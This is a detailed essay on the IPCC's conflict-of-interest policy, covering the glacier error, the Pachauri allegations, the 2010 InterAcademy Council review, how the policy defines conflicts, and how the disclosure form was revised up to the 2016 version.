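# The IPCC's Conflict-of-Interest Policy and What It Offers an AI Assessment Body

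## The glacier error, the 2010 review and the adoption of the policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations-backed body in which volunteer scientists assess published climate research for the world's governments. In May 2011 its member governments adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy. The policy requires the people who lead the IPCC and write its reports to declare relevant outside interests, such as jobs, investments and board seats. Others then decide whether those interests disqualify them. Before that, the IPCC had operated for more than twenty years without such rules for its leaders or authors. A standing international panel that assessed AI for governments would also face conflicts of interest, since many AI experts work for companies, campaign groups or governments with a stake in the findings.

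The policy came out of a 2010 review of the IPCC that followed a scandal over a false claim about Himalayan glaciers. The claim got into print through bad sourcing and careless review, not because of a conflict of interest, and the case for a conflict policy rested on other grounds.

### How an IPCC report is made

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), founded the IPCC in 1988. The InterAcademy Council (IAC), which the world's science academies created to advise international organisations, conducted the 2010 review. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), describes the IPCC's process at that time.

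Representatives of 194 governments made up the Panel, which met about once a year. For each assessment the Panel agreed on the outline of the reports and elected a Bureau of 31 people, including the Chair and the co-chairs of three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. The IPCC reviews published work and does no research of its own. Its authors draw mainly on peer-reviewed journals but also on the "grey literature" of technical reports, conference papers and official statistics.

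Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the co-chairs and vice chairs of each Working Group choose among the nominees. They appoint coordinating lead authors to run each chapter and lead authors to write it. All of these authors are volunteers, and practically all are employed elsewhere, by universities, government laboratories, non-governmental organisations and sometimes companies.

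The lead authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. A revised draft then goes to the same experts and to governments. Drafts of the fourth assessment, which came out in 2007, drew about 90,000 comments. Each chapter has two or more review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with the comments, but the lead authors have the final say over the text. The review editors are not fully independent, because the co-chairs responsible for the report choose them. Finally, government delegates and scientists go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in sessions that last several days and commonly finish with an all-night meeting. The Panel then accepts the full report without negotiating its wording line by line.

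### The claim about 2035

The error was in the chapter on Asia in the fourth assessment's Working Group II report. According to the chapter, Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than glaciers anywhere else and would very probably disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence projected that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

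Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues (2010) traced the two sentences to their sources in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to *Science*. WWF had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* news story about an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. The study did not compare the Himalaya with other ranges or give a date for the glaciers' disappearance. The second sentence looks like a miscopied line from a 1996 publication, which predicted that shrinkage for all the world's glaciers by 2350. It could hardly have referred to the Himalaya, whose glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. To vanish by 2035, those glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times faster after 1999 than in the four decades before.

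It is less clear how the year 2035 got into the *New Scientist* story. The magazine attributed the prediction to Hasnain, who denied having made it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* he added that he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier but had not asked for a correction because the story was not in a scientific journal. The glaciers are still in serious trouble. In a later article for Dialogue Earth, *Two-thirds of glacier ice in Himalayas will be lost by 2100*, the glaciologist Ann Rowan estimated that they will lose between a third and a half of their ice by the end of the century if emissions fall, and two thirds if they do not.

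The chapter had plenty of reviewers. Experts sent 882 comments on its first draft and 526 on its second, and governments sent another 145. Because the IPCC keeps a public record of comments and replies, the InterAcademy Council could reconstruct what had happened to the glacier passage. Six experts reviewed it in the first draft and none criticised it. On the second draft there were twelve expert comments, of which two bore on the false statement:

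- David Saltz of Ben Gurion University spotted the contradiction between glaciers that disappear and glaciers that still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors' note reads "Missed to clarify this one", and they left the text alone.
- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the western Himalaya and pointed to papers reporting that glaciers there were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version.

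A member of the Working Group's support staff also complained that the section had only one reference. The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for it to be supported with a reference or deleted. The authors shortened and reworded the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

The IAC committee blamed the authors for not considering good comments and the review editors for not making them do so. It also faulted how the authors checked the WWF report, since IPCC rules already required them to assess the quality of any source that had not been peer reviewed. Better information was available in the same assessment, for which Working Group I had produced a sound 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2010) pointed out. Georg Kaser, an author of that chapter, told MIT Technology Review's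 *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) that a single glaciologist from Working Group I would have caught the mistake by reading the Asia chapter carefully.

Nothing in this account suggests that anyone's personal interests caused the error. A form listing each author's shares and board seats would not have led anyone to look up the WWF report or find Fowler's papers. This kind of failure calls for stricter rules on sources and for review editors who insist on answers. The IAC recommended both, in a separate part of its report from the one on conflicts of interest.

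### The allegations against Rajendra Pachauri

The argument about conflicts of interest centred on the IPCC's Chair, Rajendra Pachauri. The IPCC did not pay him; he earned his living as head of The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a non-profit organisation in India, and he advised companies including Toyota and Credit Suisse. In December 2009 the *Sunday Telegraph*, a British newspaper, ran an article by Christopher Booker and Richard North alleging that he was making sums that "must run into millions of dollars" from firms with an interest in carbon trading.

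TERI asked the accountants KPMG to go through his finances. As Harvey (2010), in *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments*, reported for the *Financial Times*, they found that the companies' fees had all gone to TERI. The detailed figures are in Monbiot (2010), in *The Smearing of an Innocent man*, a column for the *Guardian*'s website that is openly on Pachauri's side but coincided with the newspaper's publication of the KPMG report itself. Between April 2008 and December 2009 Pachauri drew his TERI salary of £45,000 a year and, on top of it:

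- £278 from two Indian power commissions on which he served as a director;
- £498 for articles and lectures;
- at most £1,389 in book royalties and awards.

He had also passed a 200,000-rupee prize on to the institute. KPMG found no evidence that his advisory roles had brought him personal benefits that would create a conflict of interest.

The *Sunday Telegraph* took the article down and apologised in August 2010. NDTV (2010) reported that the paper accepted KPMG's finding that Pachauri had not made "millions of dollars" in recent years, and denied having meant to suggest that he was corrupt. North called the statement a "non-apology" and maintained that the article was sound. Monbiot found no evidence in North's reply for the claim about millions, and KPMG's figures are hard to dispute for the months it examined.

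They do not resolve a different complaint, about what TERI gained, made by Roger Pielke Jr., a University of Colorado professor who studied science policy and often criticised the IPCC. Hasnain had joined TERI after the fourth assessment appeared. Pielke wrote in *Sorry But This Stinks* (2010) that Hasnain and Pachauri then sought money for glacier research and cited the IPCC's findings in support. He added that Pachauri dismissed doubts about the glacier claim as "voodoo science" in the days before TERI announced its funding. Pielke considered this a plain financial conflict, if he had the timeline right, and compared it to a drug company funding the chair of a drug-safety advisory committee.

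Pielke's charge concerns how the Chair defended the claim after it was published. It does not explain how the claim came to be published in 2007, since by Pielke's own account Hasnain joined TERI only afterwards. KPMG's review does not answer the charge, because the accountants looked for personal gain, and money paid to a person's institute can matter to them even if none of it is paid to them personally. TERI had also commissioned the review, which was awkward because the review was meant to settle doubts about TERI's director.

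Nobody at the IPCC was in a position to do better, because the organisation had no declaration from Pachauri on file, no definition of a conflict of interest to judge his other roles against and no official responsible for checking. Pielke told the *New York Times* that the IPCC had no explicit conflict policy and ought to have one, and Big Think's *The NYTimes, the IPCC, and Perceived Conflict of Interest* repeated his remarks.

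### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

On 10 March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council (IAC) to review the IPCC's procedures. The IAC's press release says that the discovery of errors partly prompted the request. The IAC appointed a committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. The committee took evidence from more than 400 people, including Pielke, and reported on 30 August, about four months after it was formed. It concluded that the IPCC's assessment process had been "successful overall" but needed fundamental changes in management.

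About three pages of the report deal with conflicts of interest. The committee found that staff of the IPCC's Secretariat in Geneva came under the ethics codes of the UN agencies that employed them, but that no policy covered anyone else, including the Chair, the rest of the Bureau, the authors, and the staff of the technical support units that serve the Working Groups. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, another large international exercise, had no conflict policy for its authors either.

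People who gave evidence to the InterAcademy Council's committee had raised the lack of a conflict-of-interest policy as a concern, and the committee reported two of their examples. These were Pachauri's service as an adviser and board member for energy companies, and the practice of letting scientists who write the assessments review their own work. The committee investigated neither, saying this was outside its mandate, so its report makes no finding about Pachauri's conduct. Without relying on the glacier error, the committee argued that the IPCC offers expert judgments on questions of great public importance and can keep the public's confidence only if it pays special attention to independence and bias.

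Near the end of the report, the committee gave a further reason for having a policy. It thought companies' research and experts could add a good deal to what the IPCC knew about adaptation and cutting emissions, but it also saw that involving companies more would bring more financial conflicts.

The recommendation itself was for a "rigorous" policy covering everyone directly involved in preparing reports: the Chair and vice chairs, the Working Group co-chairs, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors and technical staff. For a model the committee turned to the US National Research Council (NRC), which ran hundreds of scientific assessments a year under a long-established policy. It suggested that the IPCC consider these features of NRC practice:

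- separating strong points of view, which can be balanced against one another, from conflicts of interest, which the organisation should avoid unless it has no alternative;
- distinguishing a current conflict, where the report's outcome could directly and predictably affect a person's interests, from a potential one;
- looking at a wide range of financial interests, from employment, consulting and shares to patents, fees and research funding;
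- considering how far authors and review editors would be assessing work that they, or their immediate employers, had produced;
- checking testimony, speeches and publications for signs of a fixed position;
- keeping confidential disclosure forms up to date, and holding regular confidential discussions of conflicts and balance for the main parts of each report.

The committee wanted the IPCC to weigh all this against the burden on unpaid authors. It also thought a senior person should read the forms and decide, and suggested giving that role to a new executive director, a post the Panel never created.

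### From Busan to Geneva

Governments had a few weeks to respond before the Panel met. The late submissions in the IPCC's *Compilation of comments received from Governments* (2010) show varying support for a conflict-of-interest policy. Italy called a rigorous policy "essential". Belgium insisted that nobody who currently held an IPCC post should chair the reform talks. Finland's list of reforms it considered important and urgent did not include a conflict-of-interest policy.

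At Busan, South Korea, in October 2010, the Panel accepted the recommendation and set up a task group to propose a policy for the next session. The group sent a first draft to governments and co-chairs on 9 February 2011, took comments until 9 March and then revised the text heavily. The IPCC's *Proposal by the Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), dated 12 April, explains that the group looked at the rules international organisations apply to their salaried staff and rejected them as unsuitable for volunteers, who might be put off. The proposal was otherwise strict. Everyone already serving would have had to file a disclosure form within two months, and a committee of five, chosen by the heads of WMO and UNEP after consulting bodies such as the IAC, would have judged the difficult cases.

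The Panel adopted a policy at its next session, in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, but sent the procedures and the form needed to run it back to the task group. It also softened the April proposal, which had counted the mere appearance of a conflict as a conflict; the adopted version treats it as something to disclose. The policy kept the NRC's distinction between bias and conflict. But none of its seventeen paragraphs deals specifically with authors who assess their own work, one of the two complaints that the IAC committee had passed on.

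The two-month deadline had also been dropped. According to the decision reproduced in the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), the Panel meant to bring everyone under the policy "as early as possible" during the fifth assessment, and no later than its 35th session. This was a loose commitment, because the fifth assessment was already under way. The Working Groups had finished choosing its authors in May 2010, before the IAC reported. Rules designed to screen people before appointment would have to apply to people halfway through a chapter, and a serious conflict might mean removing one of them. The IAC committee, however, had listed conflict of interest among the reforms that the IPCC could carry out during the fifth assessment.

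Pielke (2011), in *The Pachauri Exception?*, wrote on 6 June that he had strongly supported the policy, but had heard from colleagues inside and outside the IPCC that it might not apply to authors working on the current assessment. Pachauri then told Oliver Morton of *The Economist* that the policy was "applicable right away", but went on to qualify this for authors of the fifth assessment. Steve McIntyre, a Canadian mining consultant and persistent critic of the IPCC, took the interview as an admission. In a post on his blog, Climate Audit's *Pachauri* (2011), he accused the IPCC of sabotaging the IAC's recommendations. Two days later, Climate Audit ran a post headlined *US Science Committee Asks IPCC to Implement COI Policy* (2011).

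By July the argument had merged with a dispute over a Greenpeace employee who had helped write an IPCC report on renewable energy. The co-chair of Working Group III had defended the report. Pielke (2011), in *Why IPCC Has Lost Trust*, replied that the new policy was irrelevant because the IPCC would not apply it until some time after 2014.

The critics were right that the policy did not yet bind authors, but Working Groups I and II already had interim rules for them, and Working Group III was drafting some. Curry (2011), a post by the climate scientist Judith Curry, reproduces the text for Working Group I. It required authors and review editors to declare real, perceived or potential conflicts on a form and to confirm or update it every year. The weakness was that the forms went only to the Working Group's co-chairs, who had helped to choose the authors.

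The Panel adopted the procedures at Kampala in November 2011 and created a Conflict of Interest Committee, made up mostly of the IPCC's own elected leaders rather than the outsiders proposed in April. Bureau members, including Pachauri, had three months to file their forms. For everyone else, the interim arrangements stayed in force until the IPCC's new Executive Committee decided otherwise, and the Panel set no new date for that. Pielke's forecast was therefore wrong about the leadership, whom the policy now bound, but most of the people writing the fifth assessment continued under their Working Groups' own rules for the time being.

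The Panel held its 35th session, the deadline it had set in Abu Dhabi, in Geneva in June 2012. According to the IPCC's chronology, the Panel adopted the new committee's methods of work at that session. In a press release, the IPCC (2012) declared the whole review complete, a little over a year before the first volume of the fifth assessment came out.

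## What the policy counts as a conflict of interest

The IPCC (2011) policy defines a conflict of interest in paragraphs 11 to 16. The Panel has amended the policy three times since adopting it in Abu Dhabi in 2011, most recently in 2024, but has not changed those paragraphs. Much of their wording comes from the US National Academies, though the Panel adapted it in ways that affect who has a conflict.

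### Impaired objectivity and unfair advantage

Paragraph 11 defines a conflict of interest as any current "professional, financial or other interest" that could either significantly impair someone's objectivity in their IPCC duties or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation.

The InterAcademy Council had described a conflict as an interest that compromises a person's service. The Panel's definition says "could", so the risk is enough, and nobody has to show that an author slanted a chapter. Paragraph 13 also disregards the person's character and ability to stay objective despite the conflict. An honest author with a large holding in a wind-turbine maker therefore has a conflict when she assesses wind power. An author with no outside interests who writes a slanted chapter does not have one, and the IPCC must rely on its reviewers to catch the slant.

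The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) defines a conflict as "any financial or other interest" that could significantly impair objectivity or create an "unfair competitive advantage". The IPCC widened this definition by adding "professional" and removing "competitive". The National Academies were concerned about advantages such as a committee member profiting from confidential information or designing a grant programme to suit their own bid. Without the word "competitive", the IPCC can also count an advantage to a government or campaign group that has no commercial rivals. The IPCC also left out the National Academies' requirement that a conflict involve an interest, "ordinarily financial", that the committee's work could directly affect.

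### What a reasonable person might think

Paragraph 11 also creates a wider category, the "potential conflict of interest", which covers circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question someone's objectivity or to question whether an unfair advantage has arisen. People must disclose all such circumstances, even those that do not amount to a conflict.

"Potential" is a confusing word for this because it suggests a conflict that may arise later. The IPCC task group's April 2011 proposal used the clearer term "apparent". Suppose a cement company has paid for a laboratory at a lead author's university. The author works in another department, but an outsider who read about the gift might wonder whether her chapter on heavy industry is impartial. She should disclose the gift. Her Working Group's bureau may then find that the company has no influence over her job or research and she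 has no conflict.

This test was the IPCC's main addition to the American definition. In a background paper to its proposal, the IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) compared how other institutions dealt with appearances. The National Academies left appearances out of their definition, expecting public confidence to follow from the integrity of the work. The UK's Royal Society told its experts to consider what members of the public might reasonably think they should declare. The World Health Organization (WHO) suggested considering how a "reasonable person on the street" would see an interest. The Panel chose a position in between.

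When a bureau finds no conflict, the circumstances may still look just as bad to an outsider, who will not learn that anyone has examined them because the forms are confidential. However, the Conflict of Interest Committee has acted on appearances at least once. According to a report to the Panel, IPCC (2016), it advised the Secretariat to seat members of the Executive Committee away from their government delegations at sessions that approve reports, "to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest".

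### Conflict and bias

Paragraph 12 distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. Someone who holds a view they believe is correct, and who does not stand to gain from it personally, has no conflict. The people who select authors should balance strong views by assembling teams with different perspectives and affiliations.

Under the policy, an economist who has argued for a carbon tax for thirty years in books, newspaper columns and evidence to parliaments has no conflict of interest when she joins a chapter on carbon pricing. She may well be biased, in which case the people choosing the team should also appoint somebody who disagrees with her.

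The National Academies would begin with the same approach but might go further. Under their 2003 policy, a person who is totally committed to one point of view and unwilling to consider evidence against it cannot serve on a committee. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) keeps a version of this rule, accepting strong views as long as the person remains open to learning something that could change them. The Panel adopted the idea of balance but not the exclusion. The co-chairs can decline to select the economist if she has a closed mind, but the conflict policy gives them no grounds for doing so.

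The omission has some merit, since a closed mind is much harder to prove than a shareholding. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science, medical and engineering academies, makes a similar choice in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026). It asks prospective panel members to sign a statement about conflicts but not about bias, which it considers too subjective to judge. It does ask the nominating academies whether a candidate's past positions cast doubt on their ability to respect different views.

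Opinions can distort an assessment as much as money can. Thorstensen (2015), in *Patent-holders on expert committees*, warns that IPCC authors who regard cutting emissions as a righteous cause risk "white hat bias", which means bending evidence to serve a good end. He discusses this under conflicts of interest, but the Panel's definition classes it as bias, and the make-up of the author team protects against it.

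Affiliations are harder to classify than opinions, because the same job can be a source of bias on one committee and a conflict of interest on another. Under the National Academies' 2003 policy, an aerospace company's employee could normally serve on a broad study of proposed space missions, because the employer's general business interest counted only as a possible source of bias. The policy called for a careful look at financial interests when the question was narrower, such as whether to fund telescope A or telescope B. The IPCC policy has no comparable guidance on how a chapter's breadth affects whether an affiliation counts as a conflict.

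### Two tests that can disagree

According to one sentence in paragraph 12, people have a conflict if the results of an IPCC report could bring them "a direct and material gain". This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 11, which does not mention gain.

Suppose a lead author is assessing machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and her brother owns a company that makes them. She has no shares in it and gets no money from him. Under paragraph 11 she has a conflict, because her objectivity could suffer and a favourable chapter could give his company an unfair advantage. She doesn't have one if a conflict requires a direct and material gain for the author herself. The difference matters because an author whose conflict can't be resolved has to leave, unless she qualifies for the exception for a unique contribution.

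The best evidence for the narrow reading is the guidance that comes with the disclosure form, which tells people to disclose interests that could impair their objectivity or create an unfair advantage, "and which could result in" a direct and material gain. The "and" makes gain an extra condition. The IPCC (2011) decision that first adopted the form, at Kampala, has the same wording, so it is not a recent slip.

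The rest of the policy suggests that a conflict does not require a material gain for the individual. The policy's procedures apply to conflicts "as defined in paragraph 11", and if every conflict needed such a gain, there would be little reason to write "professional, financial or other interest" or to mention an advantage for "any person or organization". Paragraph 15 covers seats on the boards of non-profit and advocacy groups, many of them unpaid, and warns that not all such links "necessarily constitute a conflict", which implies that some do. The Panel's sentence about gain plausibly paraphrases the National Academies' remark that a conflict is more than bias and "ordinarily" involves a financial interest, but it omits "ordinarily".

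The most sensible reading is that paragraph 11 gives the definition and the sentence about gain gives the standard example, to show how a conflict differs from an opinion. A direct and material gain would then be a conflict in every normal case, but someone could have a conflict without such a gain, as long as they had some interest or duty beyond the opinion itself. The author with the brother would have a conflict if his company's fortunes could significantly affect her judgment, which seems the right test, but her opinion of the machines would not count as one.

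An unpaid seat on a charity's board is less clear-cut. An author on a forestry chapter might be a trustee of a charity that campaigns against burning wood for power. He gains nothing, but he has a duty to the charity, which is more than an opinion. The National Academies' 2003 policy covers such duties. In a similar example it gives, the current president of a professional society may have a conflict if the society has taken a fixed position on the issue. If the chapter assesses wood-burning power stations, the bureau could reasonably find a conflict. If the charity only looks after a local nature reserve, the author probably has nothing to disclose.

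The loose drafting does less harm at the disclosure stage than it could, because the form's guidance also calls for the disclosure of potential conflicts and one of the questions mentions siblings. The brother's company should therefore be on the form under either reading. But two bureaux could then look at the same form and reach opposite decisions, each with a passage to support it.

### Current interests only

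Paragraph 14 limits the policy to current interests. In an example the Panel borrowed from the National Academies, a pending job application is a current interest, but the possibility of applying one day is not. A review editor who has applied to run a hydrogen company's research department therefore has an interest to disclose while the application is open, even if his chances are poor.

The policy does not cover past interests that have expired, no longer exist and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior". An author who sold all her shares in a battery maker last year would normally meet those conditions. She would not meet them if the buyer had agreed to pay her more should the company do well, because she would still have a financial interest in it.

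It is easy to check whether someone has stopped working for a company, but they may have stopped just before disclosing their interests. A consultant who worked for a gas company for ten years and finished the week before filling in the form can argue that the interest has ended. The bureau could reply that ten years of fees may still influence him, but the policy does not specify how long such influence lasts. In 2011 the WHO avoided this argument by asking about employment and research support over the previous four years.

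The National Academies have since moved in the same direction. Their 2025 policy still disqualifies people only for current financial conflicts, but it requires committee members to disclose relevant jobs, consultancies, directorships and restricted research funding from the past five years. The disclosures appear in the committee's report. Under those rules the gas consultant could serve, and readers would know about his former client. The author who sold her battery shares would not have to disclose them, because the five-year rule doesn't cover former shareholdings.

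### "Significant and relevant"

Paragraphs 15 and 16 require people to disclose only interests that are "significant and relevant". The non-financial examples are senior editorial posts, advisory committees linked to private companies, and board seats at non-profit or advocacy groups. The financial examples are employment, consulting, investments, intellectual property, commercial interests and private-sector research support. People must also disclose significant and relevant financial interests of anyone with whom they have a substantial business or other relevant shared interest.

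The task group's April 2011 proposal was broader than the adopted policy. It covered all research funding, whereas the adopted list of examples includes only private-sector support and so no longer includes a large government grant. It also counted the interests of spouses, young children, employers and business partners. It asked people to disclose any interest that might undermine a report's credibility if it came out later, which was a demanding test but easy to understand.

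Under the adopted wording, individuals decide for themselves what is relevant, at least at first. The task group's background paper acknowledges that self-reporting is less intrusive than full disclosure of assets but may miss things. The policy deals with this only by encouraging people to seek advice when in doubt.

The policy also does not define "significant" with a figure. Under the guidance on the 2011 form, financial interests below US$10,000 would typically not count. The National Academies and the WHO then used the same threshold for shares, while the Royal Society's was £25,000. The current IPCC form has no figure. The National Academies now disregard assets worth less than $15,000, though they set no minimum for income. POGO (2021), an American watchdog group, wants them to abolish the threshold because a member of a committee on pharmaceuticals could hold assets worth up to $14,999.99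 without their counting as a financial conflict. With a threshold, people at least know in advance whether an interest counts, whereas an IPCC author with $12,000 of shares in a solar company has to guess whether that is significant.

Whether a patent creates a conflict depends largely on its relevance to what the author is writing. A chemical engineer who earns royalties from her patent on a carbon-capture process has a conflict on either test if she writes about the costs of carbon capture, because a favourable chapter could bring her money. If she writes about sea-level rise, the patent is hardly relevant. If she has assigned the patent to her university and receives no royalties, she has no direct gain, but the university could still benefit, and paragraph 11 covers an advantage for an organisation.

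Such cases are not rare. Thorstensen checked the names of 650 contributors to IPCC reports and a meeting on geoengineering against patent databases. Of the writing team for the IPCC's 2005 report on carbon capture and storage, 19.3 per cent held climate-related patents or had applied for them. The share was 25 per cent among academics and 26.9 per cent among people from business. He concludes that the presence of patent-holders signals conflicts of interest, but acknowledges that he did not establish an actual conflict in any case. His categories are broad, including patents on chemical processes and on oil, coal and gas extraction, and the figures do not show how many patents were relevant to what their holders wrote. They are better evidence of how many people would need to declare patents on a disclosure form than of how many should have stepped aside.

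### The Working Groups' interim rules

Working Groups I and II took very different approaches in their interim rules. Working Group I's co-chairs issued a guidance note on 8 October 2010. It listed five situations that definitely counted as conflicts and suggested ways to deal with them, though the text that Curry reproduces describes the system in lenient-sounding terms, as one of "self-declaration" and "self-policing". None of the five was financial, because the co-chairs left financial conflicts to the Panel's forthcoming policy. Several would be open questions under that policy or would fall outside it.

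| Working Group I's example of a conflict | Position under the Panel's policy |
|---|---|
| A lead author sits on the board of an advocacy group | The author must disclose the seat if it is significant and relevant; it may or may not be a conflict |
| A coordinating lead author is chief editor of an international peer-reviewed journal | Disclosure on the same terms, as a senior editorial role |
| A co-chair helps a major journal decide which papers go out for review | Disclosure on the same terms; the bodies that apply the policy should also consider the co-chair's greater influence over the report |
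| A lead author issues a press release that prejudges the assessment | No specific rule; a strong opinion without personal gain is bias |
| An author or review editor speaks for a national delegation | Paragraph 17 tells people to avoid approving their own text on a government's behalf, but does not mention speaking for a delegation |

Working Group II drafted its own version of the National Academies' policy. The draft covered potential conflicts and the "direct and substantial appearance" of a conflict, but it did not require a form, for confidentiality reasons. Authors and review editors disclosed their interests orally, in a private discussion with their chapter team and at least one member of the Working Group's technical support unit. The chapter team decided whether it could balance any bias. The support unit identified unacceptable conflicts, and the Working Group's bureau voted on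 whether someone should step back or leave. Co-chairs and support staff disclosed their interests to the IPCC's Chair and Secretary.

Colleagues who know the field may ask better questions than those on a form, and people may be more candid in conversation. But a conversation leaves no signed declaration to consult if someone later complains. Chapter colleagues may also find it awkward to challenge someone they have to work with for years.

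At Kampala the Panel was generous in describing the Working Groups' interim arrangements as "broadly consistent" with its own policy. Under Working Group I's rules, a lead author on the board of an advocacy group had a conflict by definition, whereas the Panel's policy left the matter open. While the interim rules remained in force, whether such a board member had a conflict could depend on which volume of the fifth assessment they were writing.

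### Principles instead of a list

Paragraph 3 describes the policy as "principles-based" and does not give an exhaustive list of criteria. The Panel could instead have built on Working Group I's approach and listed typical conflicts. The task group's background paper says it would be impossible to set out every conflict and how to handle it, because people's roles in the IPCC range from lead author to Chair and the Working Groups draw on scientific communities with different working practices. The task group also faced opposing pressures, as some governments found its first draft too elaborate, while other governments and a Working Group chair thought it not rigorous enough.

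The InterAcademy Partnership still defends this kind of flexibility. It argues that a conflict that is unacceptable on one panel may be acceptable, or even desirable, on another, and that rigid standards cannot allow for this. Much experience supports this argument, since the most knowledgeable people often hold several positions.

But the argument only rules out an exhaustive list. Working Group I had already shown that a few examples could settle common cases without covering every case, and the National Academies' 2003 policy combined principles with an appendix on different kinds of study. The Panel's paragraphs contain one worked example, the job application. Someone invited to join a chapter can learn from them roughly which interests to disclose, but often not whether the IPCC will accept those interests. Past decisions are little help because the IPCC keeps the files on individual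 cases confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

The National Academies have come closest to defining conflicts with a list. Their 2025 policy dropped the test of whether an interest could impair someone's objectivity. People now have a disqualifying conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect a financial interest of their own, or of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. They also have one if they have certain current ties, such as a job, a paid consultancy or a directorship, to an organisation with such an interest. This is far easier to apply, but it leaves out some cases that the IPCC's wording can cover. The author whose brother makes carbon-removal machines, for example, would not have a disqualifying conflict. The National Academies would probably publish the relationship instead, under a rule on facts that could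 affect public perception of the committee. Their own example is a member whose adult daughter is a vice president at a car manufacturer.

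## Who must disclose, and what the form asks

The IPCC learns about conflicts of interest mainly from a form on which people report their own interests. Everyone the policy covers must fill one in, and anyone who does not comply cannot take part in the IPCC's work. The task group that wrote the policy included voluntary disclosure as an option in its first draft. According to its background paper for the IPCC, it dropped the option because most of the governments and all of the Bureau members who responded wanted a mandatory policy.

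### Who the policy covers

Paragraph 6 of the IPCC policy lists the people who must disclose:

- the Chair, the Vice Chairs, the Working Group co-chairs and the other members of the Bureau;
- the co-chairs and bureau of the Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which develops the methods countries use to count their emissions;
- coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors;
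- the professional staff of the technical support units.

The duty applies to special reports, methodology reports and technical papers as well as the main assessments. Candidates for the Bureau file their forms before the election, and authors and review editors file theirs before appointment. Under the 2016 IPCC text, authors and review editors cannot start work until their Working Group's bureau has evaluated the forms.

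Contributing authors, who supply material for parts of a chapter, do not have to disclose anything. The task group's reason was that they have no decisive role in drafting. Lead authors do formally choose what goes in, but they ask for contributions on subjects they know less well, and may use a specialist's two paragraphs almost unchanged.

The policy does not cover Secretariat staff because they are already subject to the ethics rules of WMO and UNEP. The InterAcademy Council had wanted it to include them, though a second set of rules would probably have added little.

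Neither the policy nor the background paper explains why expert reviewers and government delegates are left out. Reviewers are probably left out because they only comment, and anyone can later look up their comments and the authors' replies. Delegates have much more power, because they negotiate the Summary for Policymakers line by line. But they are there to represent their governments, so a form designed to protect a scientist's objectivity would not suit them well.

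### The three-question form

The Panel has adopted four versions of the form, which changed as follows:

| | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 3 | 3 | 22, under nine headings | 12, under the same nine headings |
| US$10,000 figure | Guide to which financial interests are significant | Same | Annual minimum for non-financial research support and for "other" financial interests | None |
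| Details | Only "if yes" | Space after every question | Space after every question | Space after every question |
| Form requires a CV | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The original IPCC form asked whether people had any significant and relevant professional activities or financial interests that might be considered conflicts of interest, and whether anything else could affect their objectivity or independence. It said the IPCC was not asking for comprehensive lists of activities.

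These questions require candidates to give a conclusion instead of facts. A candidate who advised an energy company and thought it harmless could honestly answer "No" three times, and the committee would receive the same form from her as from someone with no outside interests.

According to a review of the policy for the Panel, IPCC (2016), all the Bureau members had filed their forms by June 2012, but some members of the Conflict of Interest Committee were concerned at how little the forms contained. The committee agreed that its chair would ask the thirteen elected members of the Executive Committee for more detail. The IPCC's *Report of the Conflict of Interest (COI) Committee* (2014) records that in October 2013 the committee also decided to ask its Expert Advisory Group, three outside specialists in conflicts of interest, how to improve the form.

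The advisers proposed a more elaborate form. The committee discussed it but recommended only a slight amendment, which the Panel approved in Copenhagen in October 2014, according to the session report, IPCC (2014). The new version kept the questions but removed the words "if yes, give details below" and put a space for details after each question.

The amendment failed its first big test, the election of a new Bureau in October 2015. Most of the forms candidates had submitted by 25 June contained three bare "No" answers. The committee's chair wrote to the national focal points, the officials who link each government to the IPCC, asking them to encourage full disclosure. Some committee members were still unhappy in September, so the Secretariat wrote to the candidates directly.

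Many candidates then supplied details. The IPCC had 87 forms by the time the Panel met in Dubrovnik, and the committee met several more times during the session to deal with people nominated from the floor. Where a form was still uninformative, the committee turned to the candidate's CV, which the election rules already required. It found no conflict of interest, but concluded that the process should not have to work this way and called for a new form.

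The form allowed a bare "No", and some candidates presumably had nothing to report, so that answer was not evidence of concealment. The CVs were a poor substitute for disclosure. They normally list jobs and appointments, which helps identify professional interests, but few people include their shares or consulting fees.

### The move to nine headings

In April 2016 the Panel asked a sub-committee to revise the form so it would produce "complete and relevant information". The sub-committee's draft, IPCC (2016), replaced the three general questions with specific ones under nine headings and asked everyone to attach a CV. The Panel adopted a version of it in Bangkok that October.

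Some of the stricter parts of the draft are missing from the adopted form:

- The draft told people to provide details even if the answer was "No", which was a direct response to what had happened in 2015.
- It asked about financial support for "you or your research unit". The adopted form asks only about "you", although companies often pay a university or laboratory and not the scientist.
- It asked whether people held any office, paid or unpaid, in which they represented interests or defended a position related to the IPCC's work.
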